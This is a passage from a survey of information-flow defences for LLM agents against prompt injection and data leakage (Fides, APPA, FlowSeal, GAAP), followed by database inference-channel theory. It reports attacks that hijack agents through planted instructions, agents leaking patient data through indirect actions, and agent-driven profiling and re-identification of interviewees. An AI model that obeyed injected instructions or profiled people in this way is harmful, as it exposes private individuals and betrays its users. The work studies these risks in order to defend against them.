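*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the choice of Python as a weakness because Python programs can change course when an error occurs and can inspect themselves while running, which makes their information flows hard to analyse. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. Denning and Denning found the same kind of leak through error handling in the 1970s.

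### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments and 36 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, after they excluded cases they believed AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

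| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and Fides raised it to 50%. Fides did not help in the travel environment because the policies there allowed many tools to run in untrusted contexts, so hiding data only confused GPT-4o. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks, and its overall completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks.

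Many of the remaining failures were intended. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In one case, the agent completed a task that the policy should have blocked. The user had asked it to change a password if a suspicious transaction appeared. The agent guessed from the transaction's size that it was suspicious, without opening its hidden description, and changed the password. Because the context stayed trusted, no policy blocked the change.

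These experiments hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. They provide good evidence about prompt injection but little about how much work an agent could do if it regularly searched documents from several permission levels and had to hide the more restricted ones.

### Dropping the labels of documents that did not matter

Siddiqui and colleagues accept that everything in the context can affect the output, and then check whether the model could have done without the restricted part. Let x be the user's request, C the retrieved documents, and y the answer. For a less restrictive label L′, let C′ be the documents whose labels are at or below L′. The system accepts L′ if

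U(y given x and C) − U(y given x and C′) ≤ λ.

Here U measures how likely the model is to produce the answer y from those documents, and λ is the loss the operator tolerates. At Acme, the system would write the project update from all three documents, then measure how likely the model would be to write the same update without the link table. If it were nearly as likely, the system would discard the first update, rerun the model on the two LOW documents, and label the new update LOW.

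The method is safe because the system releases only the second answer, which the model writes in a new run without seeing the restricted documents. An attacker could mislead the model that estimates which documents mattered, but a bad estimate makes the answer worse without making it less confidential.

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that their search always ends and never returns two labels where one is more restrictive than the other. If adding documents never makes the model's output less useful, the search finds all the least restrictive labels that qualify. But real models get distracted by extra documents, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

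A small information flow remains because the decision to release an answer as LOW depends on how the model behaved with the HIGH documents present. A reader who knows how the system works can infer from a LOW answer that the HIGH documents would not have changed it much. The answer's text contains nothing from those documents, but strict noninterference would rule out even this signal.

In a test with invented personal records, each question came with 14 documents with different labels, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combination for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 1.6% of questions with a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and 12.7% with a large one. In 20 simulated agent conversations where a less restrictive label was possible, the method found such a label in 17 conversations with the small model and 19 with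 the large one. It did worse on news articles, finding the less restrictive label in 57% of the cases that had one with the small model and 39% with the large one.

The method needs extra model calls, which can grow exponentially with the number of documents if each has its own label. With only HIGH and LOW labels, one comparison is enough. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label from improving, which makes the agent less useful without exposing anything.

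### Planning with the labels in view

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of Fides in 2026, tells the planner the current label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before the planner opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, so that the data is treated as trusted from then on. If an email contains ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

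Prudentia uses the same policy engine as Fides, so it provides the same guarantee and likewise assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trusted. A planner that ignores the advice causes more approval requests but cannot disable a check.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that because companies already require human approval for an agent's consequential actions, agents should be judged by how much they can do without asking. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, Fides reached 50.1%, and Prudentia reached 59.1%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 against 36.8 across completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

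No attack succeeded in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject malicious requests. They warn that people who see many requests start approving them without looking.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use web browsers, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval, while 14.6% to 61.1% of attacks succeeded against the basic agent, depending on the model and website. Users asked the agent to upvote a post or comment on it, and it could do both without reading any untrusted text.

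### Narrowing permissions instead of stopping

In the formal description of Fides, a failed check ends the run, although the tested version reported the failure and let the planner try something else. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after such a failure. It gives the context a set of permitted readers and a trust level, and before a tool call runs, it calculates how the call would change them. If Acme's agent is about to open the link table, the software reports that the permitted readers would shrink from all staff to those with HIGH clearance. The agent can accept the smaller set and continue, or do the reading elsewhere.

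An agent can read restricted or untrusted material in a child branch, a copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. Reading the material changes the child's label but leaves the parent conversation unchanged. The child can return a value in a form that the parent fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity from a short list.

Checking in advance also covers tools that read and send data in a single call. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checks only the context's label before the call allows it, because the ledger has not yet entered the context.

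Three of their theorems matter most for confidentiality:

- Theorem 5 shows that an agent cannot unblock a release by reading more documents, because labels only become more restrictive. It needs approval for that call, or a registered program that transforms the data or settles a missing label. If the registered steps include a way through, a search by the software will find it.
- Theorem 6 shows that a call can go ahead without meeting the release rules only if a registered authority has approved that exact call. The approval changes no label and does not carry over to later calls.
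- Theorem 8 shows that a child branch leaves its parent's label unchanged unless it returns a value. The parent's new label then combines its old one with the value's.

Kravchenko and colleagues say that this is not noninterference. APPA guarantees that an authority approved each exception and that a log records it. This guarantee requires trusting the monitor, the tool descriptions, the approved transformations and the authorities, but not the language model running the agent. An authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. If it is a model, the release depends on that model's judgement, within limits that administrators set.

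Restricting a child agent's answer to a fixed form does not make it safe to release. A choice from a short list can still reveal confidential information, and a hijacked child agent can choose a false value. Someone has to decide beforehand which label the returned value should carry.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios, instead of AgentDojo, because current models resist AgentDojo's planted instructions even without a defence. APPA completed between 176 and 180 of 200 runs with each of three models, and none of the 600 runs led to a successful attack. Removing APPA's suggestions for getting past a block lowered one model's completion rate to 35.0%, and removing child branches instead lowered it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases, so these features help the agent complete tasks but don't account for the security.

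Two versions of Fides completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp runs, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues caution that the policies they gave Fides did not express many of the benchmark's rules, such as exactly who may receive a file. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks from other developers, APPA again let no attacks through and completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. One Fides version completed more tasks than APPA with the DeepSeek model, but it let through 30% of attacks under a more hostile prompt.

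### Labels that last from one day to the next

An agent that remembers earlier work can also leak information in a later task. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, and the invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number looks like something the user already accepted. The same problem arises with confidential data when an agent stores a summary of a HIGH file on Monday and uses it in a message to LOW staff on Tuesday.

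The SPA system stores each result with its label. The next day, the planner sees only a description of the result, without its value. When the plan runs, the system restores the value with its original label. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan once, and the software checks every information flow in it before any tool runs. Information may reach a tool or the user only if that destination's policy permits the information's level of confidentiality.

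The check covers decisions as well as copied data, so it addresses the implicit flows that explicit secrecy leaves out. If a plan fails, SPA stops rather than letting the planner revise it. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that the operator set the labels and tool policies correctly.

On AgentDojo, SPA reduced successful attacks to zero, but turning on the label checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang also made AgentDojo-MQ, a version in which later requests depend on earlier ones. There, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from the integrity rules, since ordinary work often requires acting on outside information. The checks had less effect on memory. When an earlier result was available, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with the checks on and 95.4% with them off.

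### Letting the user write the rules

Fides and CaMeL need a policy before the agent starts. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a personal assistant system that builds the policy from the user's answers. Each rule allows or denies the disclosure of one kind of data to one outside party, such as a passport number to an airline. When the agent is about to disclose something that no rule covers, GAAP pauses and asks the user directly, then saves the answer.

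GAAP keeps private values in a store that the agent cannot open freely. The model writes a program that refers to each value by name, and software tracks the values as the program runs. GAAP guarantees that an attacker learns no private data except what the user's rules allow to reach the model's provider or the outside services the attacker runs. This holds even if the attacker sees everything the model receives and controls everything it writes.

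Unlike Fides, CaMeL and Prudentia, GAAP does not rely on the planner behaving correctly at all. But it does rely on the software that enforces the rules, on written descriptions of what each outside tool receives and returns, and on users who answer carefully and keep private details out of their requests. It protects only confidentiality, so a hijacked agent could still book the wrong flight.

GAAP logs past disclosures so that it can track private data that passes through other companies. If the user has given an airline a passport number, GAAP treats later replies from that airline as possibly containing it, even if they arrive weeks later in a different task. In tests on tasks and attacks from several sources, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack, including some that got private data out of other systems, and completed tasks at a similar rate to those systems. The design suits one person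 sharing data with a set of outside parties. In a company, someone other than the person asking would need to write the rules, because the person asking is often the employee whose access the rules should limit.

### A separate model as the judge

Some release decisions depend on what a text implies, such as whether an update reveals Acme's sponsor. A label on the whole context cannot determine this. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge it, but isolates that model from the conversation.

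Shim and colleagues first showed why the agent should not decide for itself what it may disclose. An earlier defence told the agent to check identity and consent in a strict order whenever someone requested information. Under the attacks its designers had considered, the agent leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of sensitive items. When Shim and colleagues used three attacks that did not look like requests for information, it leaked between 43.8% and 75.6%. In one attack, the agent tidied a shared page that mixed true and false claims about a patient, and the entries it left in place revealed which were true. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, because the agent disclosed the facts without writing any of them.

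FlowSeal labels private records by their origin and, outside the model's control, intercepts every write or share. Fixed rules determine who can see the destination and whether private data may have reached the output. If the rules cannot clear the output, FlowSeal sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model, which decides whether the text discloses them. That model never receives the attacker's messages as part of a conversation.

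Shim and colleagues prove a version of "no write down" in which restricted information can reach a less restricted destination only through this declassification step. The step is the guarantee's one weak point, because the proof does not show that the separate model judges correctly. An attacker cannot prevent the check from running but may still affect the text that the model examines. Shim and colleagues also assume honest tools and exclude prompt injection.

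Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the five other defences. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack based on a shared page got 34.7% of items past one of those defences and none past FlowSeal. The remaining leaks occur because FlowSeal lets a model decide, and they matter more if an attacker can try repeatedly.

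### The missing arithmetic

In ordinary programs, each operation has a rule for labeling its output, and these rules combine to give the label of the final result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the rule for a language model as an open problem. At present, the only sound assumption is that the output carries the labels of every input. Conservative systems such as Fides are secure under this assumption, but they need a better rule to be useful because combining all the labels blocks so much harmless work.

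Using a model to supply the missing rule weakens the guarantee. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a monitor is right 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. They think provable defences that depend on such a component may be impossible. This concern applies to FlowSeal's judge and to an APPA authority that is a model, but not to the confidentiality of Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because the second run never receives the restricted documents.

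*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three research directions. One would replace fixed labels with soft ones that estimate how much information about each source an output carries. Another would remove or alter inputs and measure how the agent's actions change, much as Siddiqui and colleagues do for whole groups of documents. The most ambitious would work out how information moves inside the model. Even with a better rule for passing labels through the model, designers would still have to decide which stretches of text get their own labels, because tokens do not come with clear boundaries between sources.

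*GIF* (2026) is an attempt at soft labels. It makes small changes to the embeddings of one passage in the context and measures how far the probabilities of the model's possible outputs shift. If they barely shift, the passage contributes little, and a policy can ignore contributions below some threshold. Because the method measures only the effect of small changes, it might not predict the effect of replacing the passage with one that has a quite different meaning, such as another sponsor's name.

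Soft labels build on an older theory, quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty. If Acme had 32 clients, each equally likely to sponsor the heat shield, the sponsor's identity would amount to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so five well-chosen yes-or-no answers would reveal it. A policy that allowed any flow under ten bits would release the whole secret, though ten bits would reveal almost nothing about a long report. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to know how small the secret is and how many answers the same reader has already received.

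## Deducing restricted facts from permitted ones

Labels stop an agent from passing on restricted data it has read, but people can still deduce a HIGH fact from LOW documents, as an Acme employee could deduce the heat shield's sponsor. Database researchers call a route from permitted data to a restricted fact an inference channel. From the 1980s, they tried to define these channels precisely enough for software to find them.

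### When permitted facts imply others

For each user, Denning's definition divides the database into VISIBLE data, which the user may read, and INVISIBLE data, which the user may not. A third set, KNOWN, contains everything the user has learned from earlier queries or other sources. Ashby and colleagues explain that there is an inference problem if KNOWN and INVISIBLE share any item.

A designer can't use this definition to predict a leak, because it doesn't specify how a fact gets into KNOWN. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proposed a definition based on inference. They write x → y if someone can infer y from x. (In Denning's lattice, the arrow means a permitted flow.) The relation is transitive, so if x → y and y → z, then x → z. A set of facts is inferentially closed if it contains every fact that someone could infer from it.

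Let E(L) be the set of all answers that users at level L may receive. The database has an inference channel if E(L) is not closed, meaning that users can infer a fact outside E(L) from the answers in it. At Acme, E(LOW) includes the project description and the client list but not the sponsor. A LOW user can infer the sponsor from the other two, so the database has an inference channel.

Goguen and Meseguer left the rules of inference open, so a designer could use logic, statistics or expert knowledge. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, points out that they ignored information outside the database and the effort an inference takes. Both omissions matter more when a language model does the reasoning.

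### Measuring how much a fact reveals

Most inferences leave some doubt. Denning and Matthew Morgenstern measured how much doubt one fact removes about another. Let H(y) be a reader's uncertainty about y, in bits, and let Hₓ(y) be the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows x. Then

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y).

The value is 0 if x reveals nothing about y, and 1 if x settles it.

Suppose Acme has eight clients and each is equally likely to be the heat shield's sponsor. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The project description rules out all but two clients, which are still equally likely, so log₂ 2 = 1 bit remains. INFER is (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.

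Because INFER is a proportion, the same value can leave very different numbers of candidates. With 1,024 clients, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits, and an INFER of 2/3 leaves about ten candidates instead of two. A single INFER limit for a whole database therefore allows much closer guesses about some secrets than about others.

Morgenstern used INFER to define the sphere of influence of a set of data he called the core. The sphere contains every item y for which some x in the core gives an INFER value above a chosen threshold. A level is safe if the sphere of influence of everything readable at that level contains nothing from a higher or unrelated level.

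Unlike Goguen and Meseguer's relation, partial inference is not transitive. In Chen's example, someone's street reveals something about that person, and the person's work on a project reveals something about the project, but the street alone reveals much less about the project. Software therefore cannot treat every chain of strong partial inferences as strong.

Denning and Morgenstern acknowledged two serious drawbacks. It is usually difficult or impossible to determine Hₓ(y), and INFER ignores how much work an inference takes. An encrypted message usually determines the original text, because someone could try every key, so INFER is 1 even though nobody could do this in practice. (Ashby and colleagues and Chen both print Hₓ(y) = 1 for this case, but complete inference leaves no uncertainty, so the value should be 0.)

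### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI classified inference channels by the kind of reasoning they require. Their workshop paper appears in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, edited by Burns (1993).

A deductive channel exists if someone can formally prove a HIGH fact from the LOW data alone. An abductive channel exists if the proof also requires other facts that the reader must know or assume. A probabilistic channel exists if LOW data make a HIGH fact more likely than an agreed limit allows. For example, an aircraft's destination may be secret while its range, load and departure airfield are not. Those facts narrow down the possible airports, and knowing which airports can handle the aircraft narrows them further.

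Chen illustrates abduction with a wartime story told by the mathematician Ulam, who worked at the secret laboratory at Los Alamos. Ulam wrote to an astronomer without saying where he was, but mentioned that he had seen the star Canopus on the horizon. He later realised that the astronomer could have worked out his latitude, because Canopus is not visible north of the 38th parallel. Neither the sighting nor the star's visibility limit was secret, and few other readers would have known the limit.

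The same thing can happen in a personnel database. In an example from Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, a designer keeps names in one table, salaries in another and the link between them in a third, secret table, much as Acme did with its projects and clients. Someone then adds each employee's start date to the salary table. Colleagues often know when a person joined, so if only one employee started on a given date, they can find that employee's salary. Moving the start dates to the table of names closes the channel. But software could not have found the problem from the labels alone, because the database doesn't record that people know one another's start dates.

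Garvey, Lunt and Stickel proposed finding such channels with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. It would start from a HIGH fact and work backwards to LOW data or to assumptions that a LOW user might know. Each proof step and assumption would add to the proof's score, and a low score would indicate a dangerous channel. The researchers reasoned that a longer proof takes a user more work and is therefore less likely to cause a leak. A security manager would judge how likely users were to know the assumed facts.

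### When one column determines another

Some inferences follow from rules that constrain the data. One such rule is a functional dependency, which requires any two rows with the same value in one column to have the same value in another. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991) give rank and salary as an example in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*.

Suppose employees at a firm can see everyone's rank but only their own salary. Ana is at rank 5 and earns 70,000. If rank determines salary, Ana knows that every colleague at rank 5 also earns 70,000. No uncertainty remains, so INFER is 1. In another of Su and Ozsoyoglu's examples, someone who can read a student's grades can work out the protected grade average.

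A related kind of rule concerns sets of values. Su and Ozsoyoglu describe a naval database in which a user knows that every warship carries the same set of weapons. From this rule and the rows about ships that the user may read, the user can reconstruct three restricted rows.

The owner could label the rule HIGH, but this achieves nothing if everyone already knows that salary depends on rank. The owner could instead label the determining column at least as high as the column it determines, which makes ranks as restricted as salaries. Staff who can't see salaries then lose access to ranks, which they may need for their work. If job titles determine ranks, the owner has to restrict job titles too.

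There may be many ways to close every channel, and the owner would like the one that hides the least. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Leonard Binns, a US government researcher, pointed out that raising a label can also open new channels. Some labels can't be raised at all, because the data are already public or the law requires their release.

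### A second path from project to client

Besides its HIGH link table, Acme might keep a LOW calendar listing the date and host of each project meeting, and a LOW visitor log listing each visitor's employer, host and date of visit. An employee looks up the heat-shield project in the calendar and finds that Lee hosted a meeting on 4 March. The visitor log shows that Lee received someone from a company on the client list that day. The employee has probably found the sponsor without reading the link table.

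Chen describes a method by Thomas Hinke that looks for such routes. It represents the data as a graph, with things such as projects and people as points and their relationships as lines. If the direct line between two points is HIGH, the software searches for another path made only of LOW lines. Some of these paths are misleading. For example, Lee may have hosted two meetings on 4 March, or the graph may connect a visitor to a company because the visitor banks there. The first search finds every route in the graph, but Hinke's approach lets experts add rules that remove the misleading ones.

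SRI developed the idea into a tool called DISSECT, which Garvey, Lunt, Stickel and Xiaolei Qian presented at a database security conference of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP, 1992). DISSECT examines a database's design (its tables, columns and labels) rather than its contents. It looks for foreign keys, columns that hold the identifier of a row in another table. If a HIGH foreign key and a chain of LOW ones connect the same two tables, DISSECT reports a possible channel. It can also look for columns of the same type that a user could match with each other.

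In an example from the conference paper, a database holds flights, missions and cargo, and the secret is which mission a flight with a given destination is on. The flight and mission tables share a flight number, so anyone can match them. The designer prevents this by labelling the mission table secret. But the cargo table is still unclassified, and someone who knows what an aircraft is carrying may guess its mission. DISSECT asks the designer about connections that the database does not contain and adds them to its graph. It can then recommend which labels to raise, based partly on how much the designer wants to avoid each change.

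The SRI researchers expected DISSECT to help remove many, but not all, of the most serious channels. The designer still had to decide whether two paths expressed the same relationship.

A file store has no comparable design for a tool to examine. At a company using an agent, the meeting might appear in a calendar invitation and the visitor in an email to reception. A language model can connect them because the same name appears in both. Checking permissions at every step of a graph search does not prevent this, because the user may read every document along the path.

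### Why no method catches every inference

Even when no outside knowledge is involved, software may be unable to decide whether a channel exists. Goguen and Meseguer noted that for most inference systems of interest, the question is at best semidecidable, meaning that a program will eventually confirm an inference that exists but may run forever if there is none. According to Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, most ordinary databases fit a simpler form of logic in which a program can always find the answer, though this can take a lot of computation. The risk of running forever arises with general rules about whole classes of things, which systems that store expert knowledge may contain.

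Refusing suspicious queries does not solve the problem either. Ashby and colleagues report a 1978 finding by Denning that a user can always deduce the answer to a restricted query from a series of permitted ones, known as a tracker. Suppose a system reports average salaries but refuses to report an average for just one person. Chen describes a way round this, which works as follows with invented figures:

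- Ana, Ben and Dara earn 50,000 on average, or 150,000 in total.
- Ben, Dara, Eli and Fay earn 45,000 on average, or 180,000 in total.
- Eli and Fay earn 44,000 on average, or 88,000 in total.

Ben and Dara therefore earn 180,000 − 88,000 = 92,000 together, so Ana earns 150,000 − 92,000 = 58,000. The system's rule permitted all three queries.

Because of trackers, much research turned to changing the answers instead. The US Census Bureau releases a separate public file drawn from a random sample, with names and exact addresses removed. It may also drop extreme cases, group incomes into ranges and add small errors. These methods work for statistics, but an agent that helps people do their jobs usually has to give exact facts.

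The most general limit is that people can draw on knowledge from outside the database. Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information people can use to make inferences. Seven are in the database or derive from it, including column names, statistics and changes over time. The other four are unrecorded knowledge of what the data mean, specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. Denning and many others excluded these four with a closed-world assumption, under which the premises and conclusion of every inference must be in the database. Ashby and colleagues conclude that a general solution is impossible, because no system can account for everything people know and every way they reason.

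### The knowledge and effort a model supplies

The closed-world assumption was never true of people, but a security manager could at least guess what a typical LOW employee knew. An agent enlarges what Denning calls the KNOWN set for every employee, by giving them access to much of the specialist knowledge in a language model's training data and often to the web. Someone who has never heard of Canopus can now ask a model where a person must be to see it on the horizon.

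Garvey, Lunt and Stickel could treat a long chain of reasoning as a form of protection because a person had to find each step. That is no longer safe either, because an agent can search a calendar and a visitor log in seconds and repeat the search for every project. Encryption still protects information because trying every key remains impractical, but inferences that used to require patience, wide reading or a good memory now take little effort.

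Much of the evidence comes from research on personal privacy. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) credits Staab and colleagues (2024) with showing that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from indirect clues spread over several remarks. Yukhymenko and colleagues later used a benchmark called SynthPAI to test the same ability across leading models.

In an example from *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the writer of a text complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work, mentions the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can conclude that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. To do this, it has to know that Melbourne is known for hook turns, that 34D is a bra size, and when *Twin Peaks* was on television. Each conclusion is an abductive inference in which the model supplies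 the missing premise. Removing names, addresses and ages from the text would not prevent these inferences, because it never contained any.

### Profiling people from a name and an employer

Chen and colleagues tested what an agent can find out about a person from public sources, starting with only a full name and a main affiliation. They profiled 30 consenting people who had been first authors of papers at a computer science conference. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, searches the web, selects promising pages, extracts facts and images, and uses what it has learned to choose its next searches. After each round, it also looks for conclusions that no single page contains. People then checked every fact.

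| Profiler | Facts per person | Accuracy of facts | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise the result as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3. Only the GPT-4o run fits that description, since the Gemini run took twice as long.

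The table overstates how much the agent inferred, because the facts include email addresses and other details anyone could find with a search engine. Researchers also leave unusually full public records, and Chen and colleagues chose them as a worst case. But both accurate agents found several times as many facts as the human experts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones could probably do better.

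One of their illustrations resembles the second path at Acme. A student posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the identifying details hidden, and says it is for their first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the site shows the region the post came from. That region has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers gives authors and their universities, so an agent can find the student's name even though the three sources share no identifier.

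Refusals gave little protection. Several models refused most of the requests without web access, but none of the five models Chen and colleagues tested with ordinary web search refused any. Gemini's separate deep research mode refused every request, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3.3% when it ran inside IcebergExplorer.

### Finding the people behind anonymous interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model found 24 that mentioned a published work. An agent with web search then looked for each publication and rated its confidence in every candidate.

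The agent gave its highest rating in seven cases. Li checked them by hand and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 interviews. Some of the works were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. In several cases, no single answer identified the project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough further detail to identify it.

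Li notified Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li had recommended withdrawing the data at least temporarily and asking for consent again. As of 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the description of the consent but had neither withdrawn the data nor asked for consent again.

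Li could confirm that a match was right, but not how many interviewees a better agent might have found, because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of their names. Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection, according to Wen and Li. Across all 1,250 interviews, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

To measure the risk on cases with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews about real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit. The model used details from web pages that each person had linked to. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers, including all personal names. Volunteers who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and Li then told agents to identify each interviewee, with up to ten web searches per interview and no access to the original Reddit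 discussions.

The five best models named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Across the six strongest models with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those proposed with high confidence. An attacker could therefore use the models' confidence ratings to discard most of the wrong answers without checking them.

Wen and Li also ran some models without web search, which directly tests the closed-world assumption. Three models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees, using only the transcript and what they had learned in training. Disconnecting an agent from the internet therefore removes only some of its outside knowledge.

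The rate of about 48% does not apply to people in general, because everyone in the test had a public profile and the interviews drew on the same kinds of page that the agents could search. The 3.4% rate from the real interviews is a better indication for a mixed group of professionals, although it counts only matches that Wen and Li could verify.

They also tested defences on a sample of interviews that at least one model could identify. After software masked names and similar terms, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. The false details resemble the cover stories that database researchers proposed in the 1990s, such as giving LOW users a false mission for a flight.

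Telling the agent to protect privacy had the largest effect, reducing correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search, and 58% of them still described what made the person distinctive. Some model configurations identified nobody correctly, even though their searches had retrieved the right person in up to 62% of interviews. A company that tests only its agent's answers would not detect that the name was already in the agent's context.

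These experiments used the public web, but a company's files may contain closer matches. An anonymous staff survey might mention a recent move from Lisbon and a battery project, and the staff directory would show who fits. For workplace systems, Tallam cites a study of 14 business scenarios in which attackers split a request into steps that each looked harmless. The attack succeeded 71% of the time. It used four mechanisms, only one of which combined identifying details, so the 71% does not measure inference alone.

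### Checking where the reasoning ends

In *Inference in MLS database systems* (1996), Donald Marks of the US Department of Defense considers databases that hold data at several security levels (MLS stands for multilevel secure). A reader may start from LOW rows, reason through any number of facts the database has never recorded, and deduce a HIGH row. Marks argued that such inference can still be controlled because the database contains both the LOW rows and the HIGH row.

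Marks's test uses material implication, in which "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose Acme has two projects described as heat shields, sponsored by different clients. Then "if a project is a heat shield, the capsule company sponsors it" is false in Acme's data, so no valid reasoning from true premises can establish it, whatever the reader knows about capsules. If the data do satisfy the implication, some outside argument might lead from the description to the sponsor, so the database should treat the pair as a possible channel. Software can search for such implications without knowing what readers know.

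The argument is correct under its assumptions, and it still holds when the reader is a language model, because no amount of knowledge makes a false implication true. But it has three weaknesses when applied to agents.

A conclusion can be tested only if the database contains it. If Acme never records who sponsors a project, there is no HIGH row to test, but an employee can still work out the sponsor. Anthropic's published interviews likewise omitted the interviewees' names, and Li found them elsewhere.

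The test also detects only conclusions that follow with certainty. If the capsule company sponsors nine of Acme's ten heat-shield projects, the implication is false, so the test finds no channel. A reader who guesses that the capsule company sponsors a given heat-shield project will still be right nine times out of ten. Marks's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the probabilistic channels that Denning and Morgenstern tried to measure.

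Finally, the test can produce too many false positives. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that an implication may hold by coincidence. If every project has a unique description, each description implies its project's sponsor in Marks's sense, even when it contains no clue about the sponsor. Almost every document in a file store is unique, so applying the test strictly would mean restricting nearly all of them.

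The idea is more useful as a check on an agent's answers. AERIE, a research project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, required designers to name the facts they wanted to protect and then searched for ways to deduce them. An agent's operator could keep a list of protected facts outside the agent's reach and compare each answer with it. FlowSeal already compares proposed text with protected records, although it relies on a model to do so. If an answer names the heat shield's sponsor, the software can block it, however the agent learned the name.

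Such a check controls only what that agent writes. The employee can still read the project description and the client list, and ask another model to connect them. To prevent that, Acme would have to restrict one of the two documents, and some employees would lose information they need.

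## Collections more sensitive than their parts

An owner who cannot stop people from combining permitted facts can give the combination a higher label than its parts. A database can enforce this rule with ordinary labels when the rule protects a link between facts (data association), but no mechanism proposed so far has successfully enforced rules about quantities of similar records (cardinal aggregation).

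### Links between two facts

The link between an employee's name and salary is the standard example of data association. The linked facts can also be about different entities. For example, the names of a government agency and a company may both be public while the contract between them is secret.

Denning and Lunt's remedy is a separate table with a higher label, and Acme uses one for its clients and another for salaries. Matching names with salaries requires the salary table, so the join automatically gives the result the higher label, unless the other tables offer another way to match the rows. A company without labels can restrict the salary table to a group of users but cannot stop them from copying it.

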